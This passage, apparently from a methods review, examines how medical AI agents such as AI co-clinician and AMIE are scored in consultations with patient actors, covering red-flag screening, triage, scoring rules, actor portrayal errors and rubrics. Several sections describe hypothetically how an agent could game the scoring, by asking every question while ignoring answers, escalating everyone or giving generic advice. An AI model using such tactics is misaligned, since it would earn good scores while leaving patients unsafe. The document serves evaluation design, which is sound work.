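To prevent this, the clinician has to ask about dangers the patient hasn't mentioned, recognise a worrying answer, and send the patient to the right place in time. The table below applies these three separate steps to the depression case in the co-clinician study. AI co-clinician did not screen properly for self-harm in that case, but the details of the failures in the table are invented.

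| Act | What a rater would look for | How an agent could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | A direct question about self-harm | It asks about sleep and appetite, then ends the call |
| Recognising | A change of course after the patient says yes | It offers sympathy and goes back to asking about sleep |
| Sending | Clear advice during the call on where to go and how soon | It suggests a routine appointment next month |

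Scores often combine asking about red flags with recognising them. Shah and colleagues give a 0 for red flags to a clinician who "fails to ask about or misses" them. Some cases barely test recognition. The script for Maria, the gastritis patient, lists sudden severe pain, vomiting blood, weight loss and fever as absent. The published script for Chris, who has a torn shoulder muscle, doesn't mention chest pain or heart disease, although his red-flag item depends on that question, so the resident playing him has to improvise a "no". An agent could therefore get full marks on both patients' red-flag items by asking every question, even if it ignored the answers.

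### Equal on triage, behind on red flags

The co-clinician study scored triage (where the patient should go) separately from red flags. AI co-clinician matched the physicians on triage but not on red flags.

| | Triage (95% confidence interval) | Red flags (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| PCPs | 92% (83–98%) | 87% (77–95%) |
| AI co-clinician | 92% (83–98%) | 67% (52–80%) |
| AI co-clinician without its Planner | 57% (42–72%) | 18% (7–30%) |
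| GPT-Realtime | 55% (40–70%) | 20% (8–32%) |

An agent can send patients to the right place without asking the right questions, as the sample dialogue in Chris's case shows. The doctor asks whether the pain spreads down the arms, whether there is any numbness and which movements hurt, then runs the empty-can test and discusses physical therapy. The doctor never asks about chest pain or heart disease, so the sample dialogue would score 0 for red flags. Home treatment is still the correct triage for Chris because the script contains no heart attack, but the same conversation would also send home a man with the same backache who was having one.

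AI co-clinician ended the unstable angina case early to send the patient to an emergency room, which is a more defensible way to lose points. Once an agent knows enough to send the patient there, most further screening won't change that decision. Shah and colleagues found consistent red-flag deficits in the high-acuity cases, so part of the 20-point gap may come from calls that the agent cut short for a good reason. The agent should still ask whether the symptoms are happening now and whether the patient is alone, since the answers affect whether to call an ambulance. A fairer scoring sheet would separate the questions that matter before the decision to escalate from those that still matter afterwards.

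The triage score also gives generous partial credit. A clinician who suggests an evaluation without saying how urgent it is or clearly where to go gets 1 out of 2. An agent that ended every call with "you should see a doctor about that" might therefore score about 50% without learning anything about the patient. GPT-Realtime and the version without the Planner scored only slightly higher than that, while AI co-clinician scored far higher, at 92%.

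### How many consultations missed the screening

AI co-clinician's red-flag average of 67% could reflect two quite different patterns of performance. Each arm had 30 consultations, and all four red-flag averages are whole multiples of 1/60, which is consistent with one item per consultation worth 0, 1 or 2 points. If so, AI co-clinician earned 40 of 60 points and could have lost the other 20 by scoring 0 in ten consultations or 1 in twenty.

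The confidence interval gives a clue, because a mixture of 0s and 2s varies more than a long run of 1s. Dividing the width of the interval by 3.92 gives the standard error:

(0.800 − 0.517) ÷ 3.92 = 0.072

Squaring this and multiplying by 30 gives a variance of about 0.157 for a single consultation, with full marks counted as 1 and half marks as 0.5. Three equations then fix the number of consultations that scored 0, 1 and 2, written as n₀, n₁ and n₂:

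n₀ + n₁ + n₂ = 30

n₁ + 2n₂ = 40

(0.25n₁ + n₂) ÷ 30 − 0.667² = 0.157

The nearest whole numbers, with the same calculation for the physicians, are:

| | Scored 0 | Scored 1 | Scored 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-clinician | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| PCPs | 1 | 6 | 23 |

These counts are estimates that assume the researchers calculated the intervals by resampling the 30 consultations independently, and rounding could shift them by one or two. If they are roughly right, AI co-clinician and the physicians did only partial screening about equally often. The main difference is that AI co-clinician scored zero for red flags in about one consultation in five, compared with about one in thirty for the physicians. This is more worrying than slightly less thorough screening in every consultation. Shah and colleagues could confirm or correct these counts by publishing the individual scores.

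### Marking a question that nobody asked

To mark an omission, a rater needs a list of questions the clinician should have asked, and writing that list takes judgement. In one back pain case, Shah and colleagues required questions about fever, chills and intravenous drug use, which can point to an infection. Chris also complains of back pain, but his red-flag item covers chest pain and cardiovascular disease. An agent that sensibly asked him about fever and drug use would get no points for it on that item.

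In the shingles case, the researchers fault AI co-clinician for not asking questions to exclude infectious causes. Shingles is itself an infection, so they presumably mean other infections that can look like it. Here too, someone without the case's own list might not have noticed the omission.

Even with a list, points for red flags can be counted under other items or domains. Maria's red-flag item covers weight loss, severe pain and anaemia, but bleeding, one of the urgent problems her clinician has to rule out, is in a separate item on associated symptoms. Chris's sheet has two red-flag items, but the one on numbness, weakness and instability counts towards history-taking, so his score in the red-flag domain includes only the other one.

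A clinician who asks about some but not all of the key red flags gets a 1, however serious the missed ones are. If a depression case listed hallucinations, heavy drinking and self-harm, an agent that asked only about drinking would get the same score as one that asked only about self-harm. Most people would consider the first agent much less safe.

Actors working from the script can also reveal warning signs before the agent asks about them. Maria's actor is meant to ask, "Could this be something serious, like an ulcer or even cancer?" If she asks this early, she all but invites the clinician to screen for warning signs. According to Chris's notes, he has had no fevers, falls or weight loss. If the resident playing him lists all of these in response to "How have you been otherwise?", he answers several screening questions that the agent never asked. To score screening fairly, a rater would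 have to record who raised each danger first.

A longer list of red-flag questions would not necessarily make patients safer. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people with back pain has a serious infection, and that 80% of them answer yes to a screening question, compared with 5% of everyone else. These figures are invented, but serious disease is usually rare in primary care. Among 10,000 patients, 8 of the 10 with the infection would say yes, and so would about 500 of the 9,990 without it. Only 8 of the 508 people who say yes, or 1.6%, would have the infection.

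An agent that sent all 508 patients to an emergency department would be wrong about 500 of them, but one that never asked would miss all 10 infections. A good clinician asks, then uses further questions to decide which of the 508 need urgent care. An item that gives full marks for asking doesn't test this second step. Case writers could test it by having some patients answer "yes" for a harmless reason, such as a fever that came with a cold and went away weeks before the back pain began.

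### What one missed question costs

Maria's red-flag item is worth 1 of her 20 points. On Chris's sheet, the item in the red-flag domain is worth 2 of 28 points, if the item on passive movement counts, and the red-flag item under history-taking is worth another 2. A clinician who never considers a heart attack can therefore lose only 2 points and still score 93% on Chris's sheet.

Shah and colleagues distinguished "non-negotiable" elements, such as identifying an emergency, from flexible ones, such as the phrasing of advice, but still scored every item from 0 to 2 and added up the scores. General ratings were even less sensitive to failures on red flags. AI co-clinician scored 8 points below the physicians on management plan quality (82% against 90%), but 20 points below them on red flags.

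A scoring rule could give a critical question more weight, or it could fail the whole consultation if the clinician doesn't ask it. The table compares these rules for two fictional clinicians who see Chris. Clinician A does everything except ask about chest pain and heart disease. Clinician B asks about both but doesn't check the back for tenderness, test passive movement or explain the recovery time.

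| Rule | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 26 of 28 (93%) | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| Red-flag item worth five times as much | 26 of 36 (72%) | 30 of 36 (83%) |
| Any critical miss fails the case | Fail | Pass |

On a plain average A looks clearly better, although B is the only one who would have caught a heart attack.

Weights for errors are hard to choose. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) based them on physicians' ratings of potential harm. Its 100 cases came from real written requests by primary care doctors for a specialist's advice. For every case, three physicians rated each possible action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, a 7 means that leaving it out could cause mild harm, and low scores mark actions that are harmful to take. Harm counted as severe only if all three raters agreed. More serious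 errors carried more weight in the score.

Measured this way, AI advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. That supports giving extra attention to what medical AI leaves out, but some omissions may be less serious than they sound. Wu and colleagues found that their automated grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The models also received the facts of the case in writing, so the test shows what they failed to recommend but gives little evidence of whether they would have asked for those facts.

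A critical-fail rule needs no weights, but it does need a pass mark. By the estimated counts for the co-clinician study, if only a score of 0 counted as a fail, AI co-clinician would pass 24 of 30 consultations (80%) and the physicians 29 of 30 (97%). If full marks were required, AI co-clinician would pass 16 (53%) and the physicians 23 (77%). The rule would also fail a clinician in 23% of consultations if each case had five critical items and the clinician got each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. A rater's mistake on a single item can fail an otherwise excellent consultation, and an agent could avoid failing by reading out a long list of dangers to every patient.

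Perhaps the best compromise is to report the average as a measure of general skill and list each critical miss beside it. Reporting that AI co-clinician did not ask a depressed patient about self-harm gives a more useful warning than reporting that it scored 69% overall.

### The agent that always escalates

An agent can also look safe by sending everyone to hospital. If a test has 90 cases that need urgent care and 10 that belong at home, an agent that escalates every time is right in 90% of cases. An agent that judges each case and is right 90% of the time for both kinds of patient gets the same overall score.

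| | Needs urgent care (90 cases) | Belongs at home (10 cases) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always escalates | 90 sent, 0 kept home | 10 sent, 0 kept home | 90% |
| Judges each case | 81 sent, 9 kept home | 1 sent, 9 kept home | 90% |

The overall scores are identical, and the indiscriminate agent looks better on emergencies alone. If half of the cases belonged at home, the indiscriminate agent would score 50% overall, while the other agent would still score 90%. With 5 emergencies and 95 patients who belong at home, which is closer to ordinary practice, the indiscriminate agent would score 5%. But with that mix, an agent that never escalated would score 95% while missing every emergency. No single mix of cases solves the problem, so researchers should report the two columns separately.

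Shah and colleagues give one triage score for all 20 cases, without separating the emergencies from cases like Chris's. Their definitions of the low scores also don't cover advice that is too urgent. A 0 is for ignoring urgency or wrongly reassuring the patient, and a 1 is for advice that lacks urgency or a clear destination, so neither fits a clinician who firmly sends Chris to an emergency department for a sore shoulder. According to the sheet, he belongs at home, so that clinician shouldn't get a 2, but the rater still has to choose between a 0 and a 1.

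Wu and colleagues handle this better in two respects. Their physicians could rate an unnecessary referral as harmful, and a simplified example lists sending a patient with an uncomplicated urinary infection to the emergency room as inappropriate. They also calculated a baseline score for a clinician who did nothing. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any AI system they evaluated. A triage study could publish two such baselines, one for a hypothetical agent that always escalates and one for an agent that never does. Anyone with the answer keys could calculate both in minutes.

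### Escalation on a form

In the AMIE video study, Nagda and colleagues scored red flags separately only in the automated tests, where a language model marked calls with a simulated patient. For the consultations with actors, they included red flags in history-taking, along with the onset of symptoms, past illnesses and other routine questions. AMIE (Video) scored 86% on history-taking and the physicians 78%. In Maria's case, screening for red flags is one of six points in that domain, so an agent could score 83% on history-taking without screening for them. The result therefore doesn't show whether AMIE overcame the weakness that Shah's team found three months earlier.

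The closest measure of escalation is the evaluators' judgement of whether each clinician made an appropriate recommendation. AMIE (Video) did so in 91% of cases, AMIE (Text) in 90% and the physicians in 83%. The difference between AMIE (Video) and the physicians could easily be due to chance (p = 0.191).

After the call, the clinicians recorded on a questionnaire whether the case "requires escalation to an IN-PERSON consultation", yes or no. A patient who needs an ambulance and a patient who needs an ear examination next week would both get a "yes". The form has separate questions about the reasons and the timing of any follow-up, so an evaluator could use those answers to distinguish the two cases, but the published percentage combines them.

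More importantly, the patient never sees the form. AMIE could talk to someone with chest pain for nine minutes without conveying any urgency, end the call, and then correctly tick "yes" on the form. Evaluators also had the recording and might have objected, but the score doesn't separate what the clinician wrote from what the patient heard. It therefore doesn't show whether AMIE told patients to seek care, how early in the call it did so, or whether they understood how urgent it was.

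A few details are available from the live consultations. One actor said that AMIE seemed more cautious than the physicians and often recommended urgent care. Notes from the actor interviews include unlocking the door as an example of a practical safety step. This suggests that at least one clinician prepared a patient for an ambulance, but it is unclear from the notes whether that was AMIE. Evaluators also noted specific cases where AMIE did not advise the patient about red-flag signs. This advice is part of getting patients to the right place in time. Maria can safely stay at home today, but she needs to know that black stools or vomiting blood would change that. Her scoring sheet gives one point for reassurance and clear home instructions, without mentioning warning signs.

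The actor's comment about urgent care makes it important to know whether the escalation errors were unnecessary referrals or missed emergencies. Evaluators disagreed with AMIE's escalation decision in 9 of 100 cases and with the physicians' in 17. If AMIE's errors were mostly unnecessary referrals and the physicians' were mostly missed emergencies, AMIE's safety advantage would be larger than these figures suggest. If the reverse was true, the physicians could be safer despite their lower score. Nagda and colleagues could settle this by counting the two kinds of error separately.

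They could also measure the delay from the existing recordings. A rater would note when the patient first reveals enough to justify urgent care, and when the clinician first tells them to get it. If a patient mentions crushing chest pain at 0:40 and the agent tells them to call an ambulance at 1:30, the delay is 50 seconds. For dangers that the patient reveals only when asked, the rater would also note how long the agent took to ask. In a call of about nine minutes, an early and a late warning could be several minutes apart. AI co-clinician ended the angina case abruptly, which lowered its scores elsewhere but might earn it a very good score on this measure.

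### Zero safety stops in 98 patients

The strongest evidence from real patients comes from a text-chat version of AMIE. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. The main analysis covers the 98 who then saw their doctor as planned. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it for any of four reasons: a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI, potential clinical harm, or the patient's own request. No physician stopped a chat.

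This is encouraging, but zero events in 98 patients doesn't mean a rate of zero. If the true rate of chats that need stopping is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 98 is (1 − *p*)⁹⁸. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/98) = 0.030

If the true rate of chats that needed stopping were about 3%, a study of this size would still have a 5% chance of recording none. At a true rate of 1%, that chance would be 37%. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. If all of those patients had used AMIE, a 3% rate would have meant about 44 chats that needed stopping.

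The patients were also unlikely to have an emergency, because clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues excluded mental health complaints because earlier simulations had not validated AMIE for them. The study therefore couldn't test the kind of screening that AI co-clinician failed in the depression case. Even so, two patients revealed during the chat that they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their chart, one pregnancy and the other mental health, and the researchers removed them. Patients can have reasons for calling that nobody knows about until the conversation starts, which makes proactive questions more important.

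Safety stops are also poor at detecting omissions. A supervisor can react immediately to dangerous advice, but cannot know that a question has been omitted until the chat ends. The supervisors spoke to each patient afterwards and could fill such gaps. On three occasions, during the chat or at the end, they added something. The first addition clarified symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency, the second clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected the date of an operation. The first two concerned red flags or escalation, but neither counted as a safety stop. Two in 100 is therefore a better estimate than zero of how often AMIE's screening needed help.

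In interviews, the supervisors named triage accuracy in urgent cases as one risk of wider use. Brodeur and colleagues also warn that chatbots working without human oversight may underestimate how urgently patients need care and deal unreliably with mental health, citing a structured test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026). Shah and colleagues cite the same test as evidence that text-based systems triage relatively poorly under certain constraints, and call AI co-clinician's result encouraging by comparison. This comparison does not show that video improves triage, because the systems and cases were different. In the AMIE video study, which used the same cases for both versions, video and text differed by only one percentage point on escalation.

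Measuring how often an agent misses an emergency would be slow in supervised clinics. By the same calculation, an agent would have to handle 59 emergencies without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%. If 1 in 100 patients has an emergency, that would take about 5,900 patients. Actors could portray 59 emergencies in a study smaller than Nagda's. Each emergency would need a matching case with the same opening complaint in which the patient should stay at home, so that an agent couldn't pass by sending everyone to hospital.

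## Patient actors as a measuring instrument

Acted emergencies are a fair test only if the actors show every clinician the same patient. If an actor winces for a physician but forgets to wince for an AI, part of the difference between the physician's score and the AI's comes from the actor. Actors can also get a fact wrong, overplay a symptom, give a hint to one clinician but not another, or change their performance as they repeat it.

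### How accurately actors portray a case

Around 1991, Tamblyn and colleagues measured how accurately actors portrayed patients in examinations of final-year medical students in Canada and the United States. *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* (Baig, Beran and colleagues, 2014) summarises the results. The actors were 93.4% accurate overall, with 93.5% for the history and 79.4% for physical findings. The overall and history figures are so close that physical findings must have made up a tiny share of the total, unless the figures come from separate analyses. The 79.4% is more relevant to a study of video examinations, and it means that about one physical finding in five was wrong. Accuracy was lowest at the start of the day, improved by the fourth to sixth session, and fell again after the seventh to tenth.

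Baig's team studied an examination for foreign-trained doctors in Alberta. Two physicians compared recordings of each actor's first, middle and last performances in the morning and afternoon with the script. Actors playing the same role mostly said the same things, but their facial expressions differed significantly. The differences were large in an emergency case, in which six actors at two sites played a woman with an ectopic pregnancy (one growing outside the womb). The table shows how many of the six performances had the physicians' full agreement on each statement.

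| | Actor 1 | Actor 2 | Actor 3 | Actor 4 | Actor 5 | Actor 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seems alert at the start | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Abdomen looks swollen | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Screams when a pressing hand lets go | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Looks pale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Volunteers facts about the main complaint (an error) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Volunteers gynaecological history (an error) | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

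The scream represents rebound tenderness, the sign that AI co-clinician invented in the pancreatitis case. The actors fully portrayed it in only 23 of 36 performances. In some of the others, the candidate may not have pressed on the abdomen and let go, which is the actor's cue to scream. Actor 6 presumably looked pale because of complexion, make-up or lighting, so the score for pallor depends partly on who was cast.

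Actor 3 showed the swollen abdomen and the scream every time but also volunteered the most information. Baig and colleagues gave this actor the highest total for the case, 38 of 60, but 12 of those points came from volunteering information, which is an error. The separate rows are therefore more informative than the total. Broad ratings can also hide such errors. In a psychiatric examination that Baig and colleagues cite, examiners rated every actor as fair or better.

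Unlike Tamblyn, Baig's team found no change over the day. How much actors tire may depend on the role. The review *Reliability in Healthcare Simulation Setting* describes actors whose performances suffered from the emotional strain of playing relatives of a child with delayed speech. In the AI studies, residents gave an average of 12 performances each over five months, and professional actors gave 20 each in the main study. Neither team reports how many performances an actor gave in a day.

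Both sets of measurements come from actors who were in the same room as the candidate. Baig's reviewers disagreed only when the recording was unclear or the actor wasn't facing the camera. In a video consultation the clinician has the same limited view, so an actor can follow the script perfectly and still fail to show the sign.

### Residents and professional actors

Shah's team chose residents for their medical knowledge. Trainees have played patients before, as in *Postgraduate trainees as simulated patients in psychiatric training*. The drawbacks are that residents follow instructions precisely and, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, probably used suitable clinical vocabulary. A real patient might say "it catches when I reach for a shelf", and the clinician would have to work out which movement that is.

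Professional actors are closer to ordinary patients in this respect, but many have worked for years in medical examinations. In an interview, one actor in the AMIE video study talked about "supinating my arm", which means turning the palm up.

| | Co-clinician study | AMIE video study |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 residents, eight of them men, with a mean age of 31 | 15 professionals, seven women and eight men, matched to each patient's sex |
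| Preparation | Standard instructions and training materials | Reading each case in advance, and a 20-case pilot to practise and calibrate delivery |
| Checks on portrayal | Investigators reviewed recordings for adherence to the procedures | None reported for the main study |
| Share of signs shown as scripted | Not reported | Not reported |
| Portrayal errors with AI and with physicians | Not reported | Not reported |

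Shah's team also set out to compare the residents' behaviour with the instruction guide when reviewing the recordings. They reported the AI's failures but not how often the residents departed from the script. A second resident replayed half the cases, which makes it possible to compare whole consultations but doesn't show whether either resident portrayed the signs correctly. For future studies, Shah and colleagues recommend professional actors and audits that include checks of consistency between actors.

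Neither team says how long its actors trained. In one study mentioned in the review of reliability, simulated patients trained for eight and a half hours to act and assess.

The AMIE video study's separate evaluators are an important safeguard because they had the script and the recording side by side, so they could notice when an actor failed to show a sign. A resident who has just forgotten to feign weakness is less likely to notice the mistake while scoring the same call. But Nagda and colleagues don't report asking their evaluators to rate the acting. Adding the question "Did the patient show the scripted signs?" would have given a portrayal score for all 300 consultations.

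The patient actor who moved the left knee instead of the right may have followed the script, misunderstood an unclear instruction or made a mistake. The published comment doesn't make clear which. If it was a mistake, AMIE faced a harder test than a physician whose patient moved the correct knee. Nagda and colleagues suggest adding deliberate mistakes to their automated tests. Scripting such mistakes for actors too would give every clinician the same chance to catch them.

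### How one forgotten sign changes a score

Suppose a clinician would earn all 28 points on Chris's sheet if the resident playing him followed the script. This time the resident forgets to feign weakness during the empty-can test and lifts the bottle easily. The clinician accurately reports the normal strength seen in the video and decides that Chris has strained a back muscle.

| Item | Weakness shown | Weakness forgotten |
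|---|---|---|
| Guides the empty-can test | 2 | 1 |
| Recognises the torn supraspinatus | 2 | 0 |
| Avoids misdiagnosing a simple strain | 2 | 0 |
| Explains a rotator cuff injury | 2 | 0 |
| All other items | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 28 (100%) | 21 (75%) |

One forgotten sign causes a drop of 25 percentage points here. A clinician might still suspect the shoulder because raising the arm hurts, so this drop is close to the worst case.

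Now suppose that an AI and a group of physicians are equally good, and that residents forget the weakness in 20% of calls with each. Both averages fall by 5 points, to 95%, and the comparison remains fair. If the residents instead forget in 30% of calls with the AI and 10% with the physicians, the total number of errors is the same, but the AI averages 92.5% and the physicians 97.5%:

false gap = points lost per error × (error rate with AI − error rate with physicians) = 25 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 5 points

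Portrayal errors can distort a comparison even at equal rates if one clinician examines more than the other. A clinician who never asks for the empty-can test can't lose points because the actor performed it wrongly. These errors therefore tend to penalise the more thorough clinician and make a real difference in examination skill look smaller.

The two studies protect against some of this. The same actor played a given case in every arm, so an actor who always underplays pain does so in every arm. Random order stops tiredness or practice from consistently favouring one arm. Shah's statistical model also adjusted for differences between actors. None of these measures corrects for actors behaving differently with an AI, and in both studies the actors could tell when they were talking to one.

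Interviews with seven of Nagda's actors suggest how that might happen. AMIE's silences made some of them wonder whether the call had dropped. An uncomfortable actor might fill a silence with a fact they were supposed to withhold, which would help AMIE. Small talk was more common with the physicians, and an actor might reveal such a fact then too. Nobody has counted any such disclosures, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

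Researchers could count the actors' errors from the existing recordings. Reviewers would watch each actor with the clinician's voice removed and a label showing which sign was due, then judge whether the sign appeared. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 62 recordings per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 30%. The AMIE video study has 100 per arm, which should be enough for signs that actors show unprompted, but the co-clinician study has only 30.

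### What actors cannot supply

Even a perfect actor does not have the illness being portrayed. A real patient's pain can change during a test, and early disease may produce a sign too faint to act. Shah and colleagues note that their cases did not cover the variation between early and late stages of a disease.

Actors also lack the fear that real patients may feel. The first AMIE study with actors, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), used 149 cases over text chat and warned against treating the results as representative of usual practice. Shah and colleagues report that when real patients later used AMIE before clinic appointments, they rated its empathy considerably lower than actors had, and point out that actors are not discussing their own health. The comparison is across studies with different versions of AMIE, so factors other than the use of actors may have contributed.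 Still, it is a good reason to doubt that the actors' empathy ratings in the video study (76% for AMIE and 69% for physicians, not a significant difference) would hold for frightened patients. The interviewed actors said they would want human contact if they were seriously ill.

Real patients may also tell an AI less than they would tell a physician. Nagda and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Reis and colleagues, which found that people described their symptoms less well when they believed they were talking to a chatbot than when they believed they were talking to a physician. Actors follow a script that gives the AI and the physician the same facts, which removes a disadvantage the AI might face in practice.

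In the gastritis case, a clinician who never learns about Maria's ibuprofen could lose up to 5 of 20 points. If real patients failed to mention the drug to an AI 10 percentage points more often than to a physician (an invented figure), the AI would lose up to 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 points on average, or 2.5% of the total. The effect might be reversed for embarrassing problems. Some of Nagda's actors preferred typing about mental or reproductive health because it felt more private. Training actors better can't show what real patients would choose to reveal about themselves.

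Shah's residents took every call on a laptop in a quiet room. Patients at home may hold a phone in one hand, sit with a bright window behind them or have a relative answering for them. Testing real patients doesn't automatically fix this. The clinic study by Brodeur and colleagues required a device other than a mobile phone, English as the primary language and an account on the clinic's website, so it also left out many of the people most likely to struggle.

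Actors can easily simulate some of these difficulties by dimming the lamp, pointing the camera at the ceiling or pretending not to know how to turn it round. Old age is harder to simulate. A 31-year-old resident can pretend to mishear an instruction but can't reproduce the combination of poor hearing, stiff joints and several illnesses that an 80-year-old might bring to the call. Nagda and colleagues call testing with older patients an essential next step, and say that the digital skills needed for video calls made older actors harder to recruit.

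### Actors nobody announced

An actor can also visit a real clinic without the doctor knowing which patient is acting, so the visit tests what the doctor does on an ordinary day. Shah and colleagues cite a 2007 review by Rethans and colleagues and a later study by Schwartz and colleagues as evidence that unannounced actors reveal substantial gaps in care that don't appear when doctors know they are being assessed.

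Actors posing as patients in clinics can measure in detail the gap between what clinicians know and what they do. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* reports 97 visits to village and township clinics in rural China by actors portraying patients with diabetes. On average, the clinicians completed 2.7 of the 9 questions and examinations that the researchers considered essential. They still recognised diabetes in about 80% of the visits where they gave a diagnosis, so scoring only the diagnosis would have missed most of the problem.

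The same method could test a video AI once a clinic uses one. Actors would book and queue like other patients and use their own phones. The clinic would need to create convincing records for them and make sure their visits didn't lead to real prescriptions or ambulances. Doctors would have to agree in advance to receive such visits at some point, and researchers should ask them afterwards whether they had suspected anyone. Unannounced actors still have no disease and still make portrayal errors, which are harder to check because a clinic may not allow recording.

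### Software patients

A language model can play a patient thousands of times. In Nagda's simulated consultations, where captions described the visible signs, the full version of AMIE (Video) scored 87% and the Talker alone scored 71%.

The Perception agent had helped most on the short clips, but here Nagda and colleagues credit the Planner with the marked improvements. That is plausible because the captions had already identified the signs, so the main difficulty was deciding what to ask and do next.

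A much larger test also gives the physical signs in words. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) converted published teaching materials into 1,638 text simulations called MedSP1000. One model plays the patient and another, the environment controller, supplies the results of tests and examinations. If the AI doctor orders an abdominal examination, the controller returns the written finding, so the doctor doesn't have to explain where to press or notice whether the patient flinches.

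Liang and colleagues discarded 56 of their 1,073 source articles because they depended on images, audio, video or other material that the simulation couldn't use. These may well include some of the cases most relevant to video consultations. Twelve clinicians reviewed 100 of the simulated encounters, and 97.7% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. They judged whether the software followed the teaching materials and answered coherently, not whether it behaved like a sick person. The best of the seven models tested, GPT-5.5, completed 60.4% of the scoring items, so the cases can still reveal gaps in the models' questioning and treatment.

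*Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared software patients with human ones. Its system, EasyMED, first classifies the doctor's question, for example as one about when the symptoms began, then looks up the matching fact and puts only that fact into words. This is a sensible way to prevent the leaks that Baig's team saw. On 58 cases, EasyMED scored 96.98 out of 100 for answer quality and the human patients scored 97.33.

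The human score is less impressive than it looks, because the dialogues come from two training books for patient actors. They show how an actor should answer, and an editor had time to remove mistakes. The software also answered a fixed list of questions taken from those dialogues, so an odd answer couldn't change what was asked next. The result shows that EasyMED comes close to a good script, but not how either would compare with a live actor, such as Actor 3, during a busy session.

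Zhang and colleagues also had 14 students train with both EasyMED and human actors. In the first two weeks, the seven who started with EasyMED improved by 15.5 points and the seven who started with actors by 12.2. The standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so the result doesn't show which was better. A session cost about $0.73 with EasyMED and $53 with an actor. The lower cost makes software attractive for repeated practice, but EasyMED works only in text, so students have no face or body to observe.

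Nagda and colleagues suggest that future simulations could use computer-generated video of patients, so that the AI would again have to look for the sign. Clinicians would first need to check that a generated tremor or limp resembled a real one. Nagda and colleagues also suggest training medical AI against simulated patients. An AI trained this way might learn patterns specific to its simulator, so researchers would need to test it on patients from a different source.

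Researchers could also combine software with recordings of people. They could film one actor doing the empty-can test with and without weakness, and the software could play the version specified in the case script whenever a clinician asks for the test. Every clinician would then see exactly the same weakness. But the recording would show the arm held correctly even after a confusing instruction, so testing how well an agent explains the manoeuvre would still require a live person who might get it wrong.

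## Rubrics, raters and agreement between them

Two raters could score the same consultation differently even if every clinician met the same patient. A rubric limits that disagreement by specifying what raters should look for and how many points each item earns.

### Building a case-specific rubric

Shah and colleagues first chose broad domains, such as history-taking and treatment, and then wrote items for each case. Every item had to meet three conditions. First, a rater had to be able to check it from the recording alone. "Shows good judgement" would fail because nobody can point to the moment when it happens. Second, the item had to be important enough that omitting it could plausibly change the assessment, the urgency or the treatment. Third, clinicians with different styles had to be able to earn the points.

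The rubrics combined required safety steps with flexible elements, such as the order of the questions. Their anchors, short descriptions of the performance that earns a 0, a 1 or a 2, came with examples of different wordings that should earn the same points.

| Domain | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | Doesn't ask about the symptom | Asks, but without details such as timing or triggers | Explores it fully, including onset, severity and what relieves it |
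| Clinical reasoning | Misses the diagnosis or chooses a dangerous one | Names it without a reason, or lists irrelevant alternatives | Gives the diagnosis, a reason and sensible alternatives |
| Communication | Explains nothing, or uses alarming or stigmatising language | Explains partly, unclearly or with jargon | Explains clearly in plain words and with empathy |
| Treatment | Offers no plan or an unsafe one | Offers a generic plan, such as "take medicine for pain" | Offers steps that suit the case and have evidence behind them |

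These anchors apply to whole domains, so they fit some items badly. One reasoning item for Chris, the construction worker with the torn shoulder muscle, is "Avoids unnecessary imaging or misdiagnosis as simple muscle strain". If a physician diagnoses the tear, explains why, and orders a scan that Chris doesn't need, the anchors suggest a 2. But the physician has made one of the two errors listed in the item, so two careful raters could easily disagree on the score.

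The team tested the cases with a trained actor and looked for rubric items that were ambiguous, repeated each other or missed important differences. Some items still overlap; for example, a clinician who recognises Chris's torn muscle earns points for that and, almost automatically, for not calling it a strain.

The raters then met, scored the same consultations and reconciled their differences, and the team finalized the rubric before the study began. Because every rater scored the same consultations, their scores before the discussion could have given the cleanest measure of agreement, but Shah and colleagues don't report how far apart those scores were.

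Raters can't resolve every disagreement through discussion. *MedQA-CS* (2024), an OSCE-style test for language models, had three experts score physical examinations in ten cases and deduct points for unnecessary ones. One expert deducted 70 points in total, another 40 and the third none. After discussing it, they concluded that the penalty depended on each expert's clinical experience, so the researchers left it out of their agreement figures. This is a problem for video consultations, where a rubric without such a penalty rewards an agent for examining more.

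### Checklists and global ratings

In a global rating, the rater makes an overall judgement of a quality such as empathy, using the same wording for every case. In 1998, Regehr, MacRae and colleagues compared global ratings with checklists in an OSCE-style examination. Shah and colleagues summarise this research as showing that global ratings were more consistent from case to case, reflected the intended skill more closely and agreed better with other measures of ability than checklists did.

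One likely reason is that checklists give points for thoroughness, but an expert often needs only a few good questions. The doctor in Chris's sample dialogue earns only 2 examination points, though an experienced examiner would probably give that doctor a high global rating.

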